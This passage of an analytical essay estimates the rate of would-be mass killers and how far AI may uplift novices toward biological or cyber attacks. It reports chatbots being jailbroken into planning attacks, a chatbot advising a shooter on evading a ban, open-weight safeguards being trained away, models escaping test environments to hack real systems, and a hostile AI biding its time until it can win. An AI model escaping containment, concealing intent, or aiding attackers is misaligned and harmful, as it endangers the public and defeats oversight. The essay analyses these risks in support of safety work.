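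Other counts differ. Global News' *How many times has a pilot intentionally brought down a plane?* cites a database that listed eight pilot suicides on commercial airliners between 1976 and the Germanwings crash. Insurance Journal (2022), using data compiled by Bloomberg, also counts eight, but over a different period and with two disputed cases. One is Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 after someone, investigators think, probably diverted it on purpose. The other is a China Eastern jet that crashed in March 2022, apparently after someone in the cockpit put it into a dive.

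The review counts flights but not pilots, so calculating a rate per pilot requires assuming an average number of airline pilots. The table shows deliberate crashes per million pilot-years for three guesses at that number, where a pilot-year is one pilot working for one year.

| Cases counted | 100,000 pilots | 200,000 pilots | 300,000 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cases not marked "probable", 1982–2015 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
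| All 6 in the review, 1982–2015 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 8 in the Bloomberg data, 1982–2022 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these rates are within a factor of about three of one in a million a year, the rate Sotos assumed for his molecular biologists. The agreement is probably a coincidence. With only six events, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about a third of the observed rate to twice it.

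Recent cases could change the count, but it is too early to add them. In October, Ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) described an Italian newspaper's claim that a flydubai co-pilot forced his aircraft into a steep dive after an earlier plan to crash it had failed. This is a press account, not an official finding. In July, CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reported that investigators of the 2025 Air India crash were in the final stages of their work and had commissioned a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind. A psychological autopsy doesn't establish that anyone crashed the plane on purpose. Even histories such as Ynet's *From MH370 to Germanwings* (2026) mix cases that investigators settled with cases they only suspected.

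The pilot rate may greatly overestimate how many people would try to kill millions. In all six cases, everyone who died was on board, and none of the pilots aimed for a populated area. This suggests that at least some of them wanted to die and disregarded the passengers, rather than trying to kill as many people as they could. Crashing a plane also takes a few minutes and no preparation beyond the pilot's normal job. Someone who had to spend months working on a weapon would have time to recover from a crisis, lose interest or attract attention.

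The rate may also be too low. Airlines and regulators screen pilots for mental illness, and most pilots have a steady job and colleagues around them. A second pilot can usually intervene. In five of the six cases, the pilot acted after the other one had left the cockpit. In the remaining case, in Tokyo in 1982, the crew wrestled the controls from the captain and 147 people survived. Kenedi and colleagues suspect that investigators avoid a finding of suicide unless the evidence is overwhelming, and treat their count as a lower limit. Their count also excludes terrorism, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who wanted to kill millions would also have little reason to become an airline pilot.

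Figures for the general population provide a rough check. Kenedi and colleagues put the US suicide rate at 13 per 100,000 people and the murder-suicide rate at less than one per 100,000. They cite a study of 408 American murder-suicides, only 10% of which involved victims outside the killer's family. If the rates are yearly, fewer than one American in a million commits a murder-suicide against people outside the family each year, and most of those cases presumably have very few victims.

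A defensible estimate is that one person in a million each year kills strangers or passengers while ending their own life. We don't know how many of them would kill everyone if they had the means. If one in a hundred would, the rate would be one in 100 million, and there would be a 1% chance of an attempt each year among a million people with the means. If nearly all of them would, we should expect about one attempt a year. The pilot cases provide no evidence about which share is closer to the truth, because no pilot has had the means to kill everyone.

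The pilot cases are better evidence on whether vetting could find dangerous holders in advance. Insurance Journal reports that most of the pilots gave no clue to colleagues, friends or family, and that an advisory panel to the US aviation regulator found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes. Kenedi and colleagues found no clear pattern of background or motive either. Some pilots had a history of mental illness, while others had money problems, trouble at work or a failing relationship, as millions of harmless people do.

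### What people say in surveys

Surveys produce much larger numbers. In one study of "dark" personality traits, such as sadism and callousness, more than 16% of over 37,000 respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them. Taken literally, their answer describes a willingness to harm others at their own expense, which the self-interest argument depends on people lacking.

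But the statement is about making "some people" suffer, not about killing everyone. A respondent may have been thinking of an abusive parent or a former boss. Respondents to personality tests are also often volunteers, so they may not represent the public. And dark traits don't necessarily make someone willing to cause mass death, since a sadist needs living victims and a narcissist needs admirers.

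The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure the "need for chaos". Its items include whether people agree that society should be burned to the ground and whether they fantasize about a disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux and colleagues (2021) used it in large surveys in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found evidence that some people who score highly want to rebuild society, while others enjoy destruction for its own sake.

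The fantasy in that questionnaire still includes survivors, and the person having it presumably expects to be among them. People who feel mistreated by society may also agree with a violent statement to express anger. The researchers designed the questionnaire to explain political behaviour, such as sharing hostile rumours online, and it doesn't identify future mass murderers.

The pilot data give some idea of how rarely suicidal thoughts lead to mass killing. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of depression among airline pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1% of pilots had recently thought about harming themselves or being better off dead. It also reports that pilot suicides accounted for 24 of 7,244 fatal US aircraft accidents between 1993 and 2012. Among 200,000 pilots, 8,200 would have such thoughts if the survey's rate applied. At the rate in the review by Kenedi and colleagues,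 one pilot would deliberately crash an airliner about every five and a half years. Even if every pilot who did so came from the 8,200, each of them would have, on average, about a 1 in 45,000 chance of doing it in a given year.

If 16% of Americans would agree with the statement about making people suffer, that is 16,000 in every 100,000, while fewer than one in 100,000 commits a murder-suicide. So multiplying the 16% by the number of people with access to AI would not give a meaningful count of potential attackers.

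Some respondents don't mean what they say. In a 2022 online poll, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes, though the true share is practically zero. People click through surveys quickly to collect a payment, or give outrageous answers for fun.

Careless answers matter more the rarer the trait is. Suppose one person in a million sincerely wants humanity to die, and 1% of respondents answer at random on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A survey of 37,000 people would have 370 random respondents, and about 148 of them would choose one of the two "agree" options. The expected number of respondents who sincerely want humanity to die is about 0.04. A larger survey wouldn't help, because both numbers would grow in proportion. Careless answers can explain only a small part of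 a result like 16%, but they would hide a group as rare as the one that matters here.

Surveys can also miss dangerous people. Someone seriously planning a mass killing would have good reason to give harmless answers, and might never take a survey. Other people openly say they would cause mass death but never act on it. Kallenborn and Ackerman recount that the Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself "without hesitating" if pressing a button would make millions of people die. He was a well-known writer and isn't known to have attacked anyone. We can't know whether he would really have pressed the button, and we can't know whether survey respondents who give similar answers would act on them either.

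### Why has almost no one tried?

A defender of the self-interest argument can point out that thousands of scientists have had dangerous knowledge for decades, yet hardly anyone has tried to cause a global catastrophe. If people willing to do so were common, there should have been more attempts by now.

How much the absence of attempts shows depends on how many people could have tried, and for how long. Suppose there have been M holder-years without an attempt, and each holder has a yearly probability p of making one. The chance of seeing none is then about e^(−Mp), as in the earlier formula. This falls to 5% when Mp is about 3. If p were above 3/M, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been less than 5%, so 3/M is the 95% upper bound on p.

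Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 10,000 holders for 20 years and none has attempted an attack. That gives 200,000 holder-years and an upper bound on p of 1.5 in 100,000 a year. If access then expanded to a million people with the same p, there could be up to 15 attempts a year, or one every three or four weeks.

Fifteen attempts a year is the upper bound at that level of confidence, and the true number could be zero. But the record is too small to separate the possibilities that matter most. If p were one in a million, roughly the rate for pilots, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing no attempts in 200,000 holder-years, compared with 100% if p were zero. Seeing none should therefore make someone only slightly more confident that p is zero, even though a million holders would make about one attempt a year if p were one in a million.

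The bound also depends on who counts as a holder. If only 100 people in the world could have carried out such an attack, 20 years without one would give an upper bound of 1.5 in 1,000, which is too high to be reassuring. If nobody could have, the record gives no evidence about how holders behave.

The upper bound also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the anthrax letters count, there was one event in the 200,000 holder-years, and the bound rises to about 2.4 in 100,000. If only an effort to kill billions counts, the letters don't qualify. Even an accurate bound would apply only to people like those 10,000, who would mostly be trained specialists with careers to protect. A million people who gained the same capability through AI would not have gone through the same selection.

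Few people have tried to cause mass death, probably in large part because few are willing to. Most people have no wish to kill anyone, and wanting to kill everyone is even more unusual. But there are several other possible explanations, and if any of them is right, more people are willing than the number of attempts suggests.

The most obvious reason people who want to cause mass death fail is incompetence. Aum had laboratories and years to prepare, and its biological attack in 1990 still failed. The Columbine bombs didn't go off. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an individual would currently find it much harder than a group to cause existential harm, but a group needs several people who share the same extreme aim. They expect that far fewer beliefs could unite a group around destroying the world than could lead one person to want it. Someone who wants to destroy the world but can't find collaborators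 may never get far enough for anybody to notice.

Attackers also tend to use weapons they know. A person who wants to kill strangers can get a gun or a vehicle more easily than an unfamiliar weapon, and can copy what earlier killers did. Kaczynski, who had a doctorate in mathematics, used home-made bombs, as did the Palm Springs attacker. Governments have been cautious about biological weapons as well. They have known about them for a century but apparently haven't used them on a large scale since the Second World War, perhaps because of the taboo or because nuclear weapons seemed a better deterrent. A preference for familiar weapons could keep p low even after a new capability became easy to use, but it would protect us much less once one person had used the capability successfully and everyone had heard about it.

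Some attempts may have gone unnoticed. A biological attack that infects nobody is easy to miss, and the public learned about Aum's early efforts only after the subway attack led the police to investigate the cult. Intelligence agencies may also have stopped other plots without announcing them. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, but even a few would matter, because the upper bound of three divided by M applies only if the true number of attempts is zero.

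## Does AI give the ability to people who have the will?

Very few people have tried to kill on a vast scale, and lack of skill is probably one of the reasons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove this obstacle by giving expert ability to people who already have the will. He takes the idea from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy observed that building nuclear weapons took rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so small groups could misuse them. He called this "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei shares the worry, though he thinks Joy was too pessimistic and rejects his proposal to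 give up whole areas of technology.

### Motive and ability

Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful, disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career. Such a person rarely wants to kill many strangers, and would lose a lot by doing it. A disturbed loner may want to kill that many people and can carry out a school shooting, but probably can't make a biological weapon.

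A scientific education unintentionally works, in part, as a security check. People in a severe crisis or consumed by a grievance are presumably less likely to finish a doctorate, and those who finish have more to lose. The argument that self-interest deters misuse therefore fits today's experts better than it fits people in general. There have been few exceptions besides Kaczynski and, if investigators were right, Ivins.

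AI could give a loner a biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint. Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months and works out what went wrong at each step. He compares this to technical support for someone who can't fix their own computer.

If he is right, wide access raises both numbers in the at-least-one formula. Suppose 10,000 specialists have a dangerous capability, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying to use it in a given year. AI then gives the same capability to a million other people. The table compares newcomers who have the same chance as the specialists with newcomers who each have a one-in-a-million chance, which is close to the rate at which airline pilots crash on purpose.

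| Who can act | Holders | Average yearly chance per holder | Expected attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Specialists and a million similar people | 1.01 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Specialists and a million ordinary people | 1.01 million | about 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |

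The bottom row has about a hundred times as many holders as the top row, and each is about ten times as likely to act, so the expected number of attempts is about a thousand times as high.

Novices would fail much more often than specialists, but they would also make a thousand times as many attempts. Even if specialists succeeded every time, novices would double the total risk if just one in a thousand of their attempts worked.

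Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against the claim that ability and motive tend to exclude each other. Amodei answers that if an attack takes great skill, the people who manage it will be skilled, whatever the general pattern. He predicts that if AI removed the barrier, many people with the motive but less ability would start attacking, as already happens with crimes that take little skill. This is plausible, but it means that the education of past attackers can't settle the question. The argument doesn't depend on ability and motive excluding each other. Even if specialists were just as likely to act as everyone else, giving a million more people access would still raise the expected number of attempts a hundredfold.

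### Do novices get further with AI?

When people at Anthropic began warning about biological risks in 2023, sceptics replied that anyone could find the same information on Google. Amodei says this was never true, because certain key steps and a lot of practical know-how aren't available there. Models have since become very good at answering questions about biology. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, found that Claude outperformed experts on several benchmarks, especially in molecular biology, including a test of troubleshooting virology experiments in which the experts answered questions within their own speciality.

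But someone who can get good answers may still be unable to do the work. The same team says that judging the risk requires testing real people on something close to the real task.

Amodei reports that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested "substantial uplift" in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. *Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than without it. The importance of a tripling depends on the starting point. It could raise a novice's chance of success from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, or from one in five to three in five. Amodei also wrote in January that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree in a field other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

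The most direct test so far gave a less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized controlled trial of its kind, in which novices carried out complex tasks in a physical laboratory with or without access to large language models (LLMs). The preregistered main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of tasks modelled on a standard virus research workflow, and access to LLMs didn't improve completion.

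However, very few people in either group completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose 5% of novices would finish without AI and 10% with it. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect that doubling only about a quarter of the time.

The researchers also found signs that participants with LLMs were more willing to start tasks and got further through the protocols, even though they didn't finish more often. These findings came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up chance patterns. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. That makes sense if the novices lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by watching and practising, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Another possible explanation is that they hadn't learned to use the models well.

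Trials on a computer can't measure that kind of skill, because nobody in them has to keep a culture free of contamination. They can test whether AI supplies knowledge and planning. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks.

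All of this evidence is also getting old. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a *sophisticated* user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Better models will probably close the gap in knowledge sooner than the gap in manual skill, but a model that could watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes might narrow both.

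### Hacking without experts

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so AI's effect on people's ability is easier to see there. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, the company had seen the same method used by every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of this method.

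The company's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. The company thinks each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are.

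It concludes that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack by how sophisticated it is. For computer crime, this confirms Amodei's claim about ability but not his claim about motive, because these attackers wanted money, secrets or political influence, and self-interest limits how much harm such people will do. Cyberattacks are also much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, as Amodei acknowledges.

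### Who has used AI for dangerous biology?

The five biological cases in Anthropic's report all involve working scientists, who seem quite different from the disturbed loner. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm. It included the cases because the research could support weapons development as well as medicine, and because the users hid who or where they were.

One researcher spent several weeks planning influenza experiments with Claude. Classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous material, confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. In a third case, when Claude refused requests from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, the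 platform sent them to a competitor's model. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, and in one of them the researcher asked Claude to describe these substances vaguely in progress reports.

These people already had training, laboratories and colleagues. AI may have saved them time, but it didn't turn novices into experts. If the cases are evidence of any danger, it is mostly that of state-supported programmes moving faster, and states usually have strong reasons to want humanity to survive. Anthropic says it doesn't regard the cases as evidence that biological threats assisted by Claude are imminent. It also looked at 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

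The report describes no novices, but that is only slightly reassuring. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so a novice who tried would probably have been blocked before doing anything significant enough for a case study. A novice might also have used another company's model. And Anthropic says overt malicious intent is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated, which suggests that the people who are easiest to catch are also the least likely to have the skill to succeed.

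### Attackers who asked a chatbot

People who want to kill have already turned to AI, mostly for help with conventional violence. Before a mass shooting in February at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to a Mother Jones investigation cited in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026). OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting, in which eight people died, but hadn't told the police, according to the Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (Novinky.cz). The attacker evidently still had access after the block. ChatGPT reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

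Organised groups have done the same. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, 2026). *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters had help from chatbots.

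Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 publicly known cases of people using AI to prepare or carry out violence, and connects them with over 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz. That is a little over two deaths per case. Even if all 30 cases had happened in a single year, there would have been only one for every 40 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The true number of cases is surely higher, because investigators don't always examine an attacker's chats or publish what they find.

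These cases show that some people with violent intentions will ask AI for help, which a defender of the self-interest argument could have doubted. They don't show how much the help mattered. People carried out school shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed, and some of these attackers would probably have killed as many people without one. To measure how much AI helped, we would need to know what each attacker would have done without it.

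*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, is sceptical about the whole subject. It expects terrorists to use commercial and open-source tools opportunistically, with a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect, and warns that speculative worst cases often shape claims about AI and terrorism. This matches the record so far, but the record provides little evidence about how people would use a capability they haven't yet had.

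### What still stands in the way?

A would-be mass killer with a capable and obedient AI still needs manual skill, materials, a place to work and enough time. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk into six parameters, including the number of people who have both the intent and the resources, the chances of technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths it might cause.

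Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, help with only some stages can greatly increase the risk while success remains rare. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a one-in-five chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is one in 3,125. If AI raises the chance to four in five for two of the stages, the attack is 16 times more likely to succeed, but it still succeeds only about once in 195 attempts. If AI does the same for all five, about one attempt in three succeeds.

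An outside observer might see little change until the last few obstacles were gone. Before then, novices would start more tasks and get further, but hardly any would finish, which is roughly what happened in the laboratory trial. So a null result on completion is good evidence that the danger hadn't arrived in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that it is far away.

Some obstacles have little to do with AI. Companies that make genetic material to order could check orders for parts of dangerous pathogens, but no US federal rule required this when Amodei wrote his essay. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports mandatory screening, which would make materials harder to get no matter how good AI becomes. Such a project also takes months, which is another obstacle.

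Refusals are the obstacle that AI companies control most directly. In November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had persuaded ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users and that the plans included a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) calls the plans viable. In a larger test, Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" information, according to the German broadcaster DW.

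Companies protect some subjects better than others, so these results don't necessarily apply to biological weapons. Amodei accepts that users can jailbreak any model, and says this is why Anthropic added classifiers for biology in 2025. He thinks they hold up well even against skilled attackers. Getting a single dangerous fact past them isn't enough, because a novice would need reliable help over weeks or months. But not every company has such classifiers, and no law requires them. A company could also save money by removing them, since in some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users.

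An attacker can also try several models and use whichever refuses least, as the platform did when it sent blocked requests to one of Claude's competitors. How well refusals protect people therefore depends on the least guarded model that can do the task, however careful the other companies are.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Refusals give much less protection in open-weight models, because users can train them away and no company can see what users ask, block their accounts or warn the police. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (November 2025), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards, described finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that people had deliberately altered to lack safeguards. Users could find them by searching for words like "uncensored". Casper added that new open-weight models were arriving every few weeks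 and were only a few months behind the best closed ones.

A developer can respond by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to unlock. But general progress in AI can outweigh this benefit. For example, suppose a model scores 30% on a test of dangerous skills, and its successor would score 90% if trained with the material and 80% without it. Leaving the material out helps, but the successor is still far more dangerous than the old model. A less careful developer could also release a similarly capable model trained on that material.

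Someone can also put omitted material back through further training. Casper estimates that careful selection of training data makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering. Even then, current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training, where each step is a small adjustment to the parameters. That may stop an impatient novice, but not someone who knows how to train models, and once one such person shares the result, everyone else can get it.

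If open-weight models stay a few months behind closed models, then refusals on closed models mostly delay misuse by a few months. That delay could be valuable, but mainly if governments use it to screen orders for genetic material or prepare treatments. On the other hand, an open-weight model doesn't give its user materials or manual skill. It therefore gives more people the ability to carry out biological attacks only to the extent that knowledge and guidance are what they lack.

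### Would such people bother?

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that a model may be useful for an attack in principle without any violent person choosing to use it that way. He believes most individual attackers are disturbed people, and biological weapons may not appeal to them because the attacker is likely to get infected, can't easily choose the victims, and doesn't get to act out a military fantasy. The months-long process may also require more patience than most of them have, even with an AI guiding every step.

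Violent people seem to copy one another's methods. Amodei notes that serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology explains the change. So people won't necessarily adopt an easier or deadlier method just because it exists.

He nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and some have already used AI in attacks. Ideologically motivated terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He also worries that advances in biology could make attacks more selective, which would attract people who hate a particular group. And the protection fails if even one person or group has both the motive to kill as many people as possible and the ability to do so.

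Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, gives some support to his point about organised terrorists. Former members told Juelich that they had started using AI years ago. Her study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, according to Ingram's *The handler was the app*. Fighters once asked AI how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that they could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A group that accepts those losses to learn a stunt is persistent, but the story also shows how much can go wrong when people try to carry out an AI's instructions.

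Some former Boko Haram members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI has remained conventional. But Boko Haram wants territory and followers, and the 9/11 hijackers died for a cause they expected others to carry on, so neither had a reason to end humanity. Amodei's examples of patience are good evidence that terrorists could cause a terrible attack, but much weaker evidence that anyone both patient and able would want to end humanity.

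To include this objection in the arithmetic, suppose one person in a million each year is willing to kill strangers while ending their own life, and only one in a thousand of those would choose a biological attack and keep at it for months. Each person with the capability then has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. The yearly chance of at least one serious attempt is 0.1% if a million people have the capability and 63% if a billion do. Lack of patience or interest could therefore keep people fairly safe while the capability is moderately widespread, but not if nearly everyone has it.

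Amodei's forecast is consistent with this. He would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and several years, with casualties possibly in the millions. He is right that the motive has to appear only once, but how long that would take and whether the attempt would work depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

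AI could also reduce the patience required. The extortionists who collected credentials from 40 organisations in 34 hours could leave nearly all of the tedious work to AI agents. Laboratory work still requires somebody to turn up day after day, unless automated equipment can do it for them. If nobody had to turn up, the objection would be much weaker, because a person's impulse might last long enough to start a process that no longer needed their attention.

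### Predictions about the first major attack

In October, Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. The paper describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI might happen. These predictions are useful because arguments about AI and terrorism are often hard to test. Casper explains the paper's definition of such an attack and some of the reasoning in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026).

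An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper says these thresholds are among those in certain laws on advanced AI. He predicts that a very large attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

That prediction rules out only a disaster involving a closed model with good safeguards, and afterward people might decide that the safeguards must have been poor because they failed. The prediction would be more informative if someone rated each model's safeguards in advance, for example by testing how often they stop dangerous requests. An attack that used one of the best-protected models would then count clearly against the prediction.

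The definition also covers events that provide little evidence about outliers. It would include an attack by an extortionist who caused a billion dollars in damage without injuring anyone, even though he wanted to live and get paid. It would also include an attack that killed 51 people, but we would learn almost nothing from it about whether one person could kill millions.

The focus on cyber, biological and chemical weapons leaves out conventional attacks, for which people have most often used AI so far. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as similarly important to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts on terrorism. This seems sensible for preventing deaths in the next few years, but whether a novice can complete a biological project from start to finish matters more for the risk to humanity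 as a whole. The best measure of that would be a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial with current models and enough participants to detect a modest effect.

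## Does this make misuse as dangerous as loss of control?

The self-interest argument was one reason to rank misuse below loss of control. Without it, misuse could still be the lesser danger for other reasons. An outlier with a powerful AI still has to complete a difficult project, overcome resistance from the many people who want to live, and do so much damage that humanity never recovers. A hostile AI might find some of this easier. Ranking the two dangers requires comparing what each could do and how soon.

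Sotos concludes in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that dangerous people deserve more attention than dangerous AI. He separates the intelligence that directs an attack from the means that do the damage, such as nuclear weapons or a laboratory. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, can't hurt anyone without some means of affecting the world, but an ordinary person with powerful means can kill on a vast scale. Stalin, for example, was able to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 only because he controlled the Soviet security forces.

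### A hostile AI as one more holder

On this view, a newly built superintelligence adds one more actor to those who can already end civilization. If it poses the same danger as each of the 3,000 people with that ability in Sotos's example, it shortens their civilization's median survival time of 231 years by 28 days.

Sotos then considers a much more hostile AI. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study existential risk put the odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%. He raises this to 5% every year, which makes the AI as dangerous as 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The result doesn't alarm him, because he thinks a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than one with an AI that hostile, and will arrive sooner.

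The next table shows how a civilization that already has 3,000 human holders would fare under different assumptions about the AI. The fourth row spreads the survey's 5% evenly over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100.

| AI's yearly chance of ending civilization | Equivalent number of people | Median survival | AI's share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 231 years | 0% |
| One in a million | 1 | 231 years, less 28 days | 0.03% |
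| One in 10,000 | 100 | 224 years | 3% |
| About one in 1,800 | about 560 | 195 years | 16% |
| 5% | 50,000 | about 13 years | 94% |

The 28-day figure therefore comes from assuming that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than a molecular biologist. With the 5% figure, the AI accounts for nearly all the danger. People would pose a greater risk than the AI only if there were more than 50,000 of them at one in a million each, or more than 50 million at one in a billion each. With a million people at one in a million each, the same AI would contribute about 5% of the risk and shorten the median wait from 8.3 months to 7.9.

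Sotos also argues that there is a limit to how much risk an AI can add. If people have a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence can raise the total by at most one percentage point. This is correct, but if AI had a 99% chance, outliers could likewise add at most one point. And the limit matters only when one of the dangers is close to certain. If each had a 10% chance, the total would be 19%, and removing either would cut it by nine points.

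### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a superintelligence starts with existing means. Sotos accepts that it might invent others, but thinks it wouldn't need to if the existing ones were unguarded. Even a brilliant plan might require objects that nobody has made yet, such as billions of doses of a virus, and the time needed to make them would give people a chance to resist. He recommends securing dangerous technologies against whoever might use them. That seems right whether or not misuse is as dangerous as loss of control, since a company that screens orders for genetic material can stop an AI's order as well as a person's.

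But an AI may not be limited to the means that people give it, because a model that can break into other computers can add to them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked real-world systems while pursuing an objective.

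Sotos also gives every holder a fixed yearly probability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He says the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to make the industry safer. Even if Amodei has an interest in the claim, he could still be right that the probability isn't fixed.

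A 5% yearly chance could also mean that the AI has a fresh 5% chance of turning on humanity each year, in which case the risk over 20 years is 64%. Or it could mean there is a 5% chance that its training made it hostile, and it is otherwise harmless. The risk then stays at 5% until someone trains a new model. Copies of one model presumably share most of its goals, so a million copies are closer to one independent chance of hostility than to a million. The motives of a million people are much closer to independent, so wide access adds more separate chances of human misuse than of AI hostility.

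On the other hand, a hostile AI that could plan might do nothing until it expected to win. Many years without incident would then be even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for people, some of whom act on impulse.

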